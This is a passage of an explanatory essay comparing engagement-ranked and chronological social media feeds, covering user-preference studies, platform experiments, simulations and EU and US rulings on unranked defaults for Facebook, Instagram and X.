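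The ranked tweets were angrier (+0.47 SD) and more partisan (+0.24 SD) than the chronological ones, and they made readers feel worse about people on the other political side (−0.17 SD). Milli and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis of the tweets' content with labels from the language model GPT-4, so the differences in content don't seem to come from how participants read the tweets. Still, the average tweet in either feed expressed less than "slight" anger, and nearly nine in ten ranked tweets contained no hostility toward political opponents.

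The researchers had expected ranking to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test whether their rankings bring people back. Instead, readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey.

The last two rows matter most for choosing between the optimizer and the default. Over all tweets, the ranked feed did slightly better than the chronological feed, by about as much as if one tweet in fifty had changed from "indifferent" to "yes". The chronological feed did better only on political tweets, where the ranked feed's disadvantage was equivalent to between one tweet in twenty and one in fifteen changing from "yes" to "indifferent". Since the ranked feed still came out ahead overall, its advantage presumably came from tweets on other subjects, such as entertainment and hobbies.

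Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Ranking therefore increased engagement, as it was designed to, but users' stated opinions of the posts barely changed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more engagement simply means happier users, though it doesn't show that ranking made the feed worse overall.

### A feed built from people's answers

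Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant. They took the roughly twenty tweets the participant had judged, put the "yes" tweets first, then the "indifferent" ones, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the engagement-ranked feed, and it was less partisan and less hostile.

The new feed was less partisan than the ranked one mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and less hostile mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds.

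This is some evidence that participants answered honestly, since people who wanted to look good would presumably have turned down attacks on their opponents too. But it also means that what people say they want can be a poor guide to what is good for a society, even if it is a fair guide to what is good for them. Milli and colleagues note that earlier research on Facebook found the opposite pattern for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference showed people less of their own group. They suggest that political loyalty may be partly a considered preference, not only an impulse.

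With only three possible answers, many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties against hostile tweets instead of at random, the feed had much less hostility and didn't show people more tweets from their own side. A platform could apparently respect users' stated preferences and still have some freedom to pursue other aims.

These numbers have several limitations. The study re-ranked twenty tweets, half of which the engagement model picked, so it shows little about what a platform could build from the thousands available to it. Civil posts from the other side may have been rare in such a small pool. The participants came from an online crowd-working site, and 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. They were also more often Democrats (56% against 43%). They rated every tweet, whereas a person scrolling can skip an unwanted one in a second, so an average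 rating doesn't quite measure the value of a feed. The study also captured each feed at a single moment, or a few moments within two weeks. Experiments that change people's feeds for weeks are a better guide to lasting effects.

### News sources and satisfaction

A second comparison on the same platform is less favorable to the default. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed 243 users of X (formerly Twitter) in late 2023. After a week of observation only, a browser extension restricted each person to the ranked feed for one week and the chronological feed for another, in random order.

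News links were much rarer in the ranked condition, at 0.94% of tweets against 3.26%. But the sources were less extreme, by about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 42, and agreed less with the reader's own politics. The researchers had predicted the opposite for both extremity and agreement. The lower agreement is likely because people follow accounts they agree with, and a chronological feed shows only those accounts, while X's ranked feed also shows accounts they don't follow. The paper's abstract describes the ranked news as slightly more reliable, but that difference was not statistically significant.

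The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the angrier tweets that Milli and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues used a commercial rating service to score news outlets, not what people wrote, and a furious tweet can link to a moderate newspaper. Their scores also excluded tweets without a news link, which were the great majority. The platform had also changed a good deal in the nine months between the studies.

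Wang and colleagues also asked people to rate their satisfaction with their experience on the platform from 1 to 5. The averages were not really different, at 3.23 for the chronological week and 3.21 for the ranked week. Yet in the ranked week people loaded about 700 more tweets, and liked, shared or commented on about 20 more. As with the Twitter users in the earlier study, engagement rose without a matching rise in what people reported.

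Satisfaction was highest in the first week (3.38), when participants could use whichever feed they liked. During that week, 43% of them saw tweets from both feeds. Wang and colleagues conclude that people disliked losing the choice. That is plausible, but the free week always came first, so a general decline in enthusiasm over the three weeks could also explain the result.

### Facebook's test of an unranked feed

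Facebook's own evidence mostly favors ranking. In February 2018, a researcher there switched off almost all ranking for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported the results from internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had disclosed. Users hid 50% more posts. Hiding a post is a deliberate rejection, so it is better evidence of what people want than a click or a pause. Back-and-forth comments between friends, which Facebook was trying to increase, fell by 20%, and people were starting to visit less often. Measures of harmful content rose sharply, even though the researcher had left a first layer of filtering in place.

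People also spent more time scrolling and saw more ads, so Facebook earned more. In *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin summarize the researcher's two guesses about why. People may have been scrolling in frustration, looking for something interesting, or the posts may have given them fewer reasons to click away to other pages. If the first guess is right, people spent more time in the feed because it got worse. Kleinberg's model doesn't include searching, but it also shows that session length can be a misleading measure, though this time theensuing error made the default look better than it was.

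Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) argues that the test undermines the case for getting rid of recommendations. The results do count against the default Facebook tried. Users hid more posts, but they also got through more posts, so some of the increase would have happened even if the posts had been just as good. Users also saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. Facebook's ranking normally pushes such posts far down because users complain about them. A chronological feed of only followed accounts would have left them out.

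There is also the question of whom people had befriended. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, describe a presentation from May 2018 in which a Facebook employee asked whether ranking was good. The employee answered "probably", and noted that usage falls at once wherever Facebook turns ranking off. But the employee also argued that ranking makes it nearly free to add a friend with whom you have little in common, because you will rarely see that person's posts. People then collect such friends. If this is right, switching off ranking overnight gives them a feed full of acquaintances they would never have added under time order, and the test makes the default look worse than it would be for someone who had always used it. (Other employees disagreed with the presentation in the comments.)

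Facebook was still running the test when the researcher wrote it up, so the long-run effect on visits and revenue is unknown. The company kept ranking its feed, and Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes several machine-learning models that work together to select and order posts.

### How the question changes the answer

None of these studies compares engagement ranking with a random order. The closest is Kim and colleagues' study of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. The participants had a minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much they would like to see similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources, but they had not engaged with high-quality sources any more than with low-quality ones.

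Next, each participant arranged a feed for an invented person, choosing from fifteen posts. The researchers compared these feeds with randomly ordered feeds and with one that sorted the same posts by the total engagement they had originally received. The engagement feed resembled the participants' feeds less than it resembled the random ones. Ranking by engagement therefore tended to go against what participants thought the person should see, and a random order would have come closer on average.

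That result is the clearest win for a random default in any of these studies, but it is also one of the weakest pieces of evidence. The researchers chose fifteen posts that mixed conspiracy theories and hyper-partisan pages with fact-checkers and science magazines, so the most popular posts could easily differ from the best ones. The engagement feed used totals across everyone, whereas a real platform predicts what a particular user will engage with. Participants were picked for the gap between their stated and revealed preferences, yet four still built feeds that resembled the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would, and two wanted a trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which outlets were reliable. Three of those four participants were Republicans, and the sample included only four Republicans.

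The participants' feeds mixed left and right about as much as the engagement feed did, and several people said they wanted the invented reader to see both sides, whereas Milli and colleagues' participants mostly screened out the other side. The balanced supply of posts explains some of this difference, but so does the task. People judging tweets one at a time for themselves are inclined to reject each one that annoys them, while people designing a whole feed for somebody else think about balance. Both tasks elicit stated preferences, and it isn't obvious which are closer to a person's reflective goals.

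The benefit of asking users what they want may also depend on how carefully a platform asks. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), one group of participants compared a baseline feed with a feed built from an interview about what they wanted. They preferred the interview-built feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. Another group specified their feeds by hand in a structured format, and their preferences split almost evenly, 33% to 28%.

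Ratings of individual posts can't capture some of what people like about chronological order. In *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon*, eight of eleven interviewees liked it because it was transparent. They knew why each post was there and could trust that a friend's post would appear. The interviewees had chosen a network without engagement ranking, so we can't assume the average user of Facebook or X would agree. But for people who value this transparency, a ranked feed could lack it even if they preferred every post in that feed.

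## What happens when feed ranking is switched off, on or replaced

People's ratings of single posts can't show how weeks or months on a different feed would affect them, so researchers have to change the feed itself to find out. One such test ran on Facebook and Instagram from September 24 to December 23, 2020, around the US presidential election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random sample of consenting users a chronological feed, while a control group kept the platforms' usual ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an article from Guess's own school, Princeton SPIA.

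### Three months of time order

With the chronological feed, people spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that some of that time went to TikTok and YouTube, which also rank their feeds.

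The chronological feed also changed what people saw, with mixed results. On Facebook, it cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by about 70%. On Instagram, it raised that share by about 20%. People saw more political content on both platforms. Facebook users also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their share of content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from politically opposed sources fell from 20.7% to 18.7%.

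Time order did not significantly change affective polarization (hostility toward the other party compared with warmth toward one's own), disagreement on issues, political knowledge or the other main attitudes the researchers measured. They had expected it to reduce polarization and to leave people knowing less about the campaign.

Kleinberg's model suggests that a fall in visits is better evidence than a fall in time spent that users are worse off. Cunningham and colleagues report that when several platforms kept some users on chronological feeds for long periods, those users visited substantially less often, and the effect lasted months or years. This counts against chronological feeds, although people also open apps out of habit.

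The ranked feeds scored posts on quality as well as predicted engagement. Staff at several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that posts with higher predicted engagement tend to be lower in quality, especially when they concern politics or health. The quality scores, rather than the engagement predictions, may therefore explain why Facebook's ranked feed had a smaller share of untrustworthy content than its time-ordered feed.

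Facebook had tested something close to this by removing some of the quality terms from ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group was slightly more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. A team that judged ranking changes by a month of engagement would have removed the quality terms and reduced engagement over time.

The default feeds in these tests weren't purely chronological. Cunningham and colleagues call the 2020 feeds "semi-chronological" and note that such feeds typically keep some quality filters and rules about variety. The results also depend on which posts the platform puts in order. Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, point out that Facebook's pool of possible posts includes group activity and friends' comments, which is tolerable only because ranking hides most of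 it. They expect that a feed of only friends' original posts, newest first, would have performed very differently.

### The emergency changes of 2020

After election day, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. These changes altered the ranked feed, which was the control condition, partway through the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Using separate data on link views, Bagchi's team found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the months after November 3.

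Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed's share is set to 100, the ranked feed's is about 59. Suppose the emergency changes lowered the ranked figure by 24% for the whole experiment and did not affect the chronological one. Without them, the ranked figure would have been 59 / 0.76, or about 78. By this rough estimate, the ranked feed's share would have been 22% lower than the chronological feed's, instead of 41% lower.

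The real correction could be smaller, because nearly six of the experiment's thirteen weeks came before the election. It could also be larger, because, as Bagchi and colleagues note, a surge in false stories about the election might have hidden part of the drop. The two teams also measured different things. Guess and colleagues counted all posts by accounts with two or more reports against them, while the critics counted links to outlets with poor ratings for factual reporting. Ranking probably reduced untrustworthy content in late 2020, but it's hard to say by how much, or whether it does so in an ordinary month.

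The original researchers replied in a letter to *Science*. They had cautioned in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. The study's independent rapporteur told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely, while Meta maintained that it had been forthcoming, as Courthouse News reported.

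The episode doesn't clearly favor either kind of feed. A chronological feed is easier to study, because a platform can't adjust it from week to week without anyone noticing. But being able to adjust a ranked feed may have let Facebook reduce misinformation quickly when it wanted to. Bagchi and colleagues suggest keeping such measures in place all year. They also cite employees who say the company withdrew them for the sake of growth.

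### What ranking leaves behind

Switching ranking off in 2020 had no detectable effect on attitudes, but ranking could still have a political effect if that effect remains after the ranking stops. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both switching ranking off and switching it on. In the summer of 2023, working without X's cooperation, they randomly assigned active US users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had been using the ranked feed beforehand and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could compare people who switched with people who stayed, starting from either feed.

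The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Switching ranking on had statistically significant effects on engagement and the four political measures. None of the effects in the other column are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
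| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news views combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

These shifts are modest. For example, 25% of the people who moved to the ranked feed thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

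Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed had a smaller share of posts from news outlets (11% rather than 27%) and a larger share from political activists (27% rather than 22%). The share of conservative posts was also higher, at 17.1% rather than 14.6%, while the share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. After the seven weeks, people assigned to the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

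By contrast, people who left the ranked feed didn't significantly change which kinds of account they followed, so they kept seeing posts from accounts that ranking had helped them find. In that sense, engagement ranking still partly shaped their chronological feeds.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the shift in opinion. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed. In that group, 11.7% of those assigned to ranking followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of the others, a difference of about ten people. The comparison of chronological feeds also uses a small sample.

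X showed the ranked feed unless users chose otherwise, so the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed had picked it, and most had presumably seen ranking before. They were somewhat older and better educated than the rest, and more interested in news. Adjusting for such traits made little difference to the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may differ in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. People who want more control might simply react more strongly to a ranked feed.

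A move to the right isn't in itself a harm, and users' well-being didn't change in either direction. The result is relevant here because people's views shifted with a more engaging feed, and returning to the default for seven weeks didn't reverse the shift. A platform that wanted its default to be independent of past ranking would also have to deal with the list of followed accounts, perhaps by asking users which ones they still want.

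This also changes how to read the 2020 experiment, whose participants had used ranked feeds for years. The lack of any effect on their attitudes is evidence about removing ranking from people it had already influenced, but only weak evidence about people who never had a ranked feed. A simpler explanation for at least part of the null result is that, as Iyer and Schroeder argue, most people hold stable views on things they care about, and changing one source of information for three months rarely changes those views. An internal Facebook study similarly found that large ranking changes had no measurable effect on well-being.

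### A different ranking in place of the old one

Platforms can also keep ranking and change what it favors. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that rearranged their ranked feeds. A language model scored each political post on eight warning signs, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of the eight made up about a tenth of what participants saw. The extension changed nothing for the first three days, then spent a week moving these posts down for some users and adding more of them for others.

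People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale than their control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Anger and sadness changed in the expected directions in surveys the extension placed in the feed, but not in a survey after the experiment. Neither group's engagement changed significantly. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience.

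So a narrow change to ranking altered feelings that several months of chronological order had not. One reason may be that chronological order affects all posts, not just hostile ones. It removes any boost hostile posts get from engagement, but also any filter that was holding back other material, and the two effects may partly cancel out. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only Democrats and Republicans with a fair amount of politics in their feeds, and they asked about feelings within days.

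A longer test used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X. In Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 9,386 people used a browser extension between September 2024 and February 2025, and the researchers randomly gave each person either the platforms' own rankings or one of five alternatives:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
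- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which liberals took conservative positions or the reverse.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- *Add News* inserted articles from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests.

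Together, the five reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler toward their own side. The two largest reductions, and the only ones significant on their own, were for *Add News* (0.044 SD) and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* (0.042 SD). The pooled result on polarization deserves some caution because it is only just significant and was one of ten planned main outcomes. But all five estimates are reductions, and the change in warmth is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

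Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If platforms had already tuned their rankings perfectly for time spent, any change should have reduced it. On X, at least, it seems that a different ranking could increase active time and make people slightly less hostile.

However, an index of users' reported experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 SD, mostly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news is unpleasant to read, and that these rankings may have pushed out posts people valued. A ranking can evidently serve a goal many people share, such as a less hostile country, while making the feed a little worse for the person reading it. Well-being and knowledge of the news didn't change, even for those who got extra news.

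The control group in both studies kept the platform's ranking. The studies show that some alternative objectives can beat an engagement-based one on particular measures, but they don't compare a better objective with a plain default. That comparison would require adding a chronological group to the same experiment.

### How people game a chronological feed

In a chronological feed, each new post goes to the top and pushes the others down one place. *Steering Social Activity* (2018) therefore defines an account's rank in a follower's feed as the number of posts others have made since its latest one. An account can return to the top just by posting again.

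Suppose a reader follows 21 accounts, each of which posts once an hour at random times. Each account then supplies 1/21 of the feed, or 4.8%, and the chance that it has at least one post among the latest ten is

1 − (20/21)¹⁰ ≈ 39%

If one account starts posting five times an hour, it supplies 5/25 of the feed, or 20%, and its chance of being in the latest ten rises to

1 − (20/25)¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The extra posts don't have to be good. If the other twenty accounts do the same, they are all back at 4.8% and 39%, but the reader now receives 105 posts an hour instead of 21. The latest ten posts then cover less than six minutes instead of almost half an hour.

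Even when a feed is left unoptimized, the accounts posting to it can optimize their timing. In a time-ordered feed, an account can gain visibility without posting more by posting when others are quiet. *Smart broadcasting* (2016) treats the choice of when to post as an optimization problem, and measures success by how long at least one of the account's posts is among the most recent in its followers' feeds. In tests on Twitter data, assuming time-ordered feeds, its method made posts consistently more visible than the alternatives did.

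If a feed contains only followed accounts, readers can limit frequent posters by unfollowing them. This works less well when the feed also includes groups, pages and friends' comments, as Facebook's does. Iyer and Schroeder note that a chronological version of that feed would have no penalty for "hyper-active attention seekers". A platform could add one without predicting clicks, for instance by showing at most two posts from any account in each batch of twenty. Such a cap would still be a default in the sense used here, because it is a fixed rule, but somebody would have to choose the number.

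### If everyone's feed changed

All of these experiments changed some people's feeds while leaving everyone else's unchanged. In the 2020 study, as Iyer notes, participants with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked. Researchers have tried to get around this limitation with simulations.

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built an artificial platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on US survey data. The users could post, repost and follow one another. Half of each ten-post timeline came from accounts the user followed and half from other accounts, with popular posts favored. Attention became very unequal. The Gini coefficient for followers was 0.83, where 0 means everyone has the same number and a value close to 1 means a few people have nearly all of them.

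The researchers then put the posts from unfollowed accounts in time order. The coefficient dropped to 0.51, and the most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203. This makes sense, since popularity no longer brought further exposure. But users still mostly followed people of their own party, and the link between having extreme views and many followers grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more among unfiltered posts. That link was weak to begin with, at a correlation of 0.11, and language models may not respond to provocation as people do. The simulation also picked users at random to act at each step, so no user could gain an advantage by posting more often.

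Pisani and colleagues found more favorable results for a chronological feed in their model of Italian political and news accounts on Twitter. When everyone had this feed in the simulation, users spread their retweets across more accounts, and the audiences of different groups of accounts overlapped more. Overlap increased in every run, and it still increased in 86% of runs when only a tenth of users had the feed. Retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user per month, though they rose in about a third of the months.

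The two simulations don't necessarily conflict, because one measures whether people follow their own party and the other measures whether accounts share an audience. But Pisani and colleagues assume that users of a chronological feed see only accounts they have retweeted in the previous month, in proportion to how much those accounts post. With no ranking system in this setup to concentrate attention on a few favorites, a wider spread is close to what one would expect. They also assume that politicians and news outlets would post the same things after the change as before it.

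Milli and colleagues point out that the 2020 experiment couldn't capture how ranking alters what people produce. Iyer and Schroeder think the largest effects of engagement ranking may come through publishers and politicians who learn that divisive posts spread. No publisher would change its output because a few thousand readers had been moved to another feed, so experiments on individual users could miss the main benefit of abandoning engagement ranking. Stray and colleagues make the same argument for their alternative rankings, and expect polarization to fall further if a platform adopted one for everybody.

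The direction of the effect is less certain for chronological feeds. A politician whose followers all had them would gain less from an outrageous post, because replies and shares would no longer push it up those feeds. But they would gain more from posting every hour. Nobody has measured which incentive would have more effect on what people write, and Iyer and Schroeder doubt that anyone could run the necessary experiment, which would mean assigning whole communities at random for years.

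## Laws and court orders that require an unranked feed

Legislators can change the feeds of a whole country or age group at once, which no research team can. The European Union requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on a profile of the reader, but allows them to show a profiled feed by default. Laws in California and New York make the feed without a profile the default for minors, and platforms may personalize it only if a parent agrees.

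The difference could be large. Enrollment in the retirement plans described earlier was at least twice as high when it was automatic as when employees had to ask for it. Teenagers may care more about their feeds than new employees do about their pensions, but under the two state laws they can't switch without a parent's consent.

The feed people see first may also matter. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, X users' views didn't shift back when ranking was switched off. If teenagers respond the same way, starting on an unranked feed would protect them from ranking's influence on their views, but switching to one a year later would leave much of that influence in place.

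These laws restrict the use of information about the reader but don't forbid optimization itself. A platform could apparently satisfy the European rule by sorting posts by total likes, in the same order for everyone, because that wouldn't involve profiling. Kim and colleagues tested a feed roughly like this, and it matched what participants thought a reader should see less closely than a random order did.

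### Article 38 and the Amsterdam ruling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users of very large platforms the option of recommendations that don't rely on profiling. Article 27 requires platforms to explain their recommender systems and let users control them, and Article 25 prohibits designs that manipulate people's choices ("dark patterns"). *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the first court case to apply these articles to a feed.

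Facebook and Instagram already had an unprofiled feed when the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025. Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that Meta hid the feed behind a logo and that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as direct messages. The apps also went back to the profiled feed at the start of every session and when users moved between sections.

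On October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken the law. The court reasoned that users choose the unprofiled feed deliberately, and that moving to another part of the app isn't a choice to undo it. It said that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. The court ordered Meta to keep a Dutch user's choice in place across sections and sessions. It also wanted the option to be as easy to find as the one in the comments section, where users can tap "For you" or "Latest".

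Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the parliamentary election at the end of October. If the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have lapsed before Meta finished the changes. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal postponed the deadline to December 31, which was after the election. Meta released the new design on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling, but around 4% of users still didn't have it in mid-March.

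Meta also appealed, but one working day before the hearing it withdrew its substantive objections and contested only procedural points, such as whether the case was urgent. The appeal court upheld the ruling on March 10, 2026, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026). EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026) reports that the court also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million because the earlier limit was "an insufficient incentive for compliance". Dutch users can now choose a feed of posts from the accounts they follow, newest first.

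Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews how the lower courts applied the law but not their findings of fact. Fabbri thinks a win for Meta could bring back the design used in the rest of the EU. The ruling applies only in the Netherlands. By July 2026 the European Commission, the main enforcer of the law for platforms this large, had not issued an official interpretation of what Article 27 requires of these controls.

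### Unranked by default in California and New York

California's SB 976 bans "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. The law defines these feeds by how a platform builds them, so the label doesn't require evidence of addiction. Project DISCO's *Case Note* summarizes the law as covering services that generate content from information provided by or associated with the user.

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged the law. The district court said it couldn't rule on the feed provisions as a whole because the record didn't show how far they reached across the internet, according to Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let most of the law take effect. Meta then failed to get a preliminary injunction against the law, and in August 2026 it asked for one to last during its appeal, as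 MLex's *Meta seeks stay of Calif. social-media addiction law pending appeal* (2026) reports.

New York passed its Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act in 2024, and it takes effect on January 25, 2027. The state's attorney general released the final rules in July 2026. Without verifiable parental consent, a covered platform may not show a minor an "addictive feed" or send notifications at night, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026). When the state proposed the rules, AM 920 The Answer's *New York's ban on addictive social media feeds for kids takes shape* reported that minors would instead see posts from accounts they follow. That would presumably change TikTok most, since its main feed relies heavily on accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

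The rules apply to platforms that get at least 20% of their user traffic interactions from personalized feeds, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026).

A separate default for minors also requires platforms to know who is a minor. New York will make platforms verify the age of anyone who claims to be over 17, for example through government ID, an image or video, or a cross-check of email and phone number, according to PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules for legislation restricting social media* (2026). At least at the time of the Ninth Circuit's ruling, California applied its restrictions only where the platform had "actual knowledge" of a user's age. That is less intrusive, but a 15-year-old who gives a false birth year would presumably still get the ranked feed.

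### The New Mexico order and Meta's settlement

In August 2026 Bryan Biedscheid, a judge in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, ordered Meta to make Facebook and Instagram safer for minors. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that he left algorithmic content recommendations alone. The court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) confirms this, granting "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms".

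He found that Meta designed its platforms to maximize engagement, that the features it used for this harm teenagers, and that a recommendation algorithm can have goals other than engagement. An internal presentation from 2023 described the ranking for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms".

But he considered the state's requests too vague to measure, and thought they would interfere too much with Meta's business, like putting a factory into receivership to stop its pollution. Because they would also change how the platforms display content, he concluded that they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He added that restricting recommendations at Meta alone could damage the company, because its competitors use them too and weren't part of the case.

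A chronological default would meet the first of these objections better than an improved ranking would. A court can check whether a feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, but it can't easily check whether an algorithm promotes well-being. The other objections would mostly remain, since a chronological feed also changes how posts appear and the court order would still have bound only Meta.

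The judge did restrict recommending accounts, as opposed to posts. Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an adult who has no connection to it. In 2019 an internal Meta document reported that 26% of the people the company recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. The recommender was working as Meta designed it, suggesting accounts a user would probably engage with. Here a fixed rule is clearly safer than the optimizer, and it seems to have little downside, because adults can still search by name for a child they know.

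Otherwise, he tried to limit the design's effects without changing the ranking. Minors get at most 90 hours a month across the two apps, or about three hours a day. Meta must hide like counts by default and stop most push notifications to minors at night and during school hours. The company said it would appeal.

Twenty days later Meta reached a settlement with 52 attorneys general, not including New Mexico's. Meta (2026) says teenagers will be able to choose a feed without personalized recommendations as their default, and parents will be able to require it. The company will periodically remind teenagers of the option, but they will keep the ranked feed unless they or their parents change it.

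*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) quotes Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University, who called this a major missed opportunity. She noted that few people change their default settings and that the option covers only the home feed. The Dutch order also covers Reels, the apps' short videos.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Feed at the start | Who can change it | Status |
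|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 38 | Users of very large platforms | Usually profiled | The user | In force |
| Amsterdam ruling | Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram | Profiled, until the user makes a lasting choice | The user | Meta complied in January 2026 and has gone to the Supreme Court |
| California, SB 976 | Minors | Not personalized | A parent | Mostly allowed to take effect; Meta has appealed |
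| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Minors | Not personalized | A parent | Takes effect January 25, 2027 |
| Meta's settlement | Minors in participating states and territories | Personalized | The teenager or a parent | Agreed in August 2026, subject to a judge's approval |
| New Mexico order | Minors in New Mexico | No rule on ranking posts | – | Meta said it would appeal |

### How many people use the unranked feed

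There seem to be no public figures on how many Facebook or Instagram users choose the unprofiled feed. The European Commission was still looking for such data in August 2025, when it invited bids for research on topics including how often people switch to a feed without profiling.

Indirect evidence from X suggests that a sizable minority of people will use a time-ordered feed if it is easy to reach. About a quarter of the people in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had already chosen the chronological feed, and over two-fifths of those in Wang and colleagues' smaller study saw tweets from both feeds when they were free to choose. These volunteers were probably more interested in their feeds than most people, so the share among all users may well be lower.

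The design of the option affects how often people use the unprofiled feed. Suppose 20% of users want it, but the app resets their choice every session and they remember to switch only half the time. The feed will account for 10% of sessions, and a platform could cite that figure as proof of low demand. If choosing the feed also makes messages harder to reach, some people will reject it for reasons unrelated to the order of the posts. Meta could measure much of this by comparing Dutch users, whose choice now persists, with users in neighboring countries.

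### Free speech and the quality of the posts

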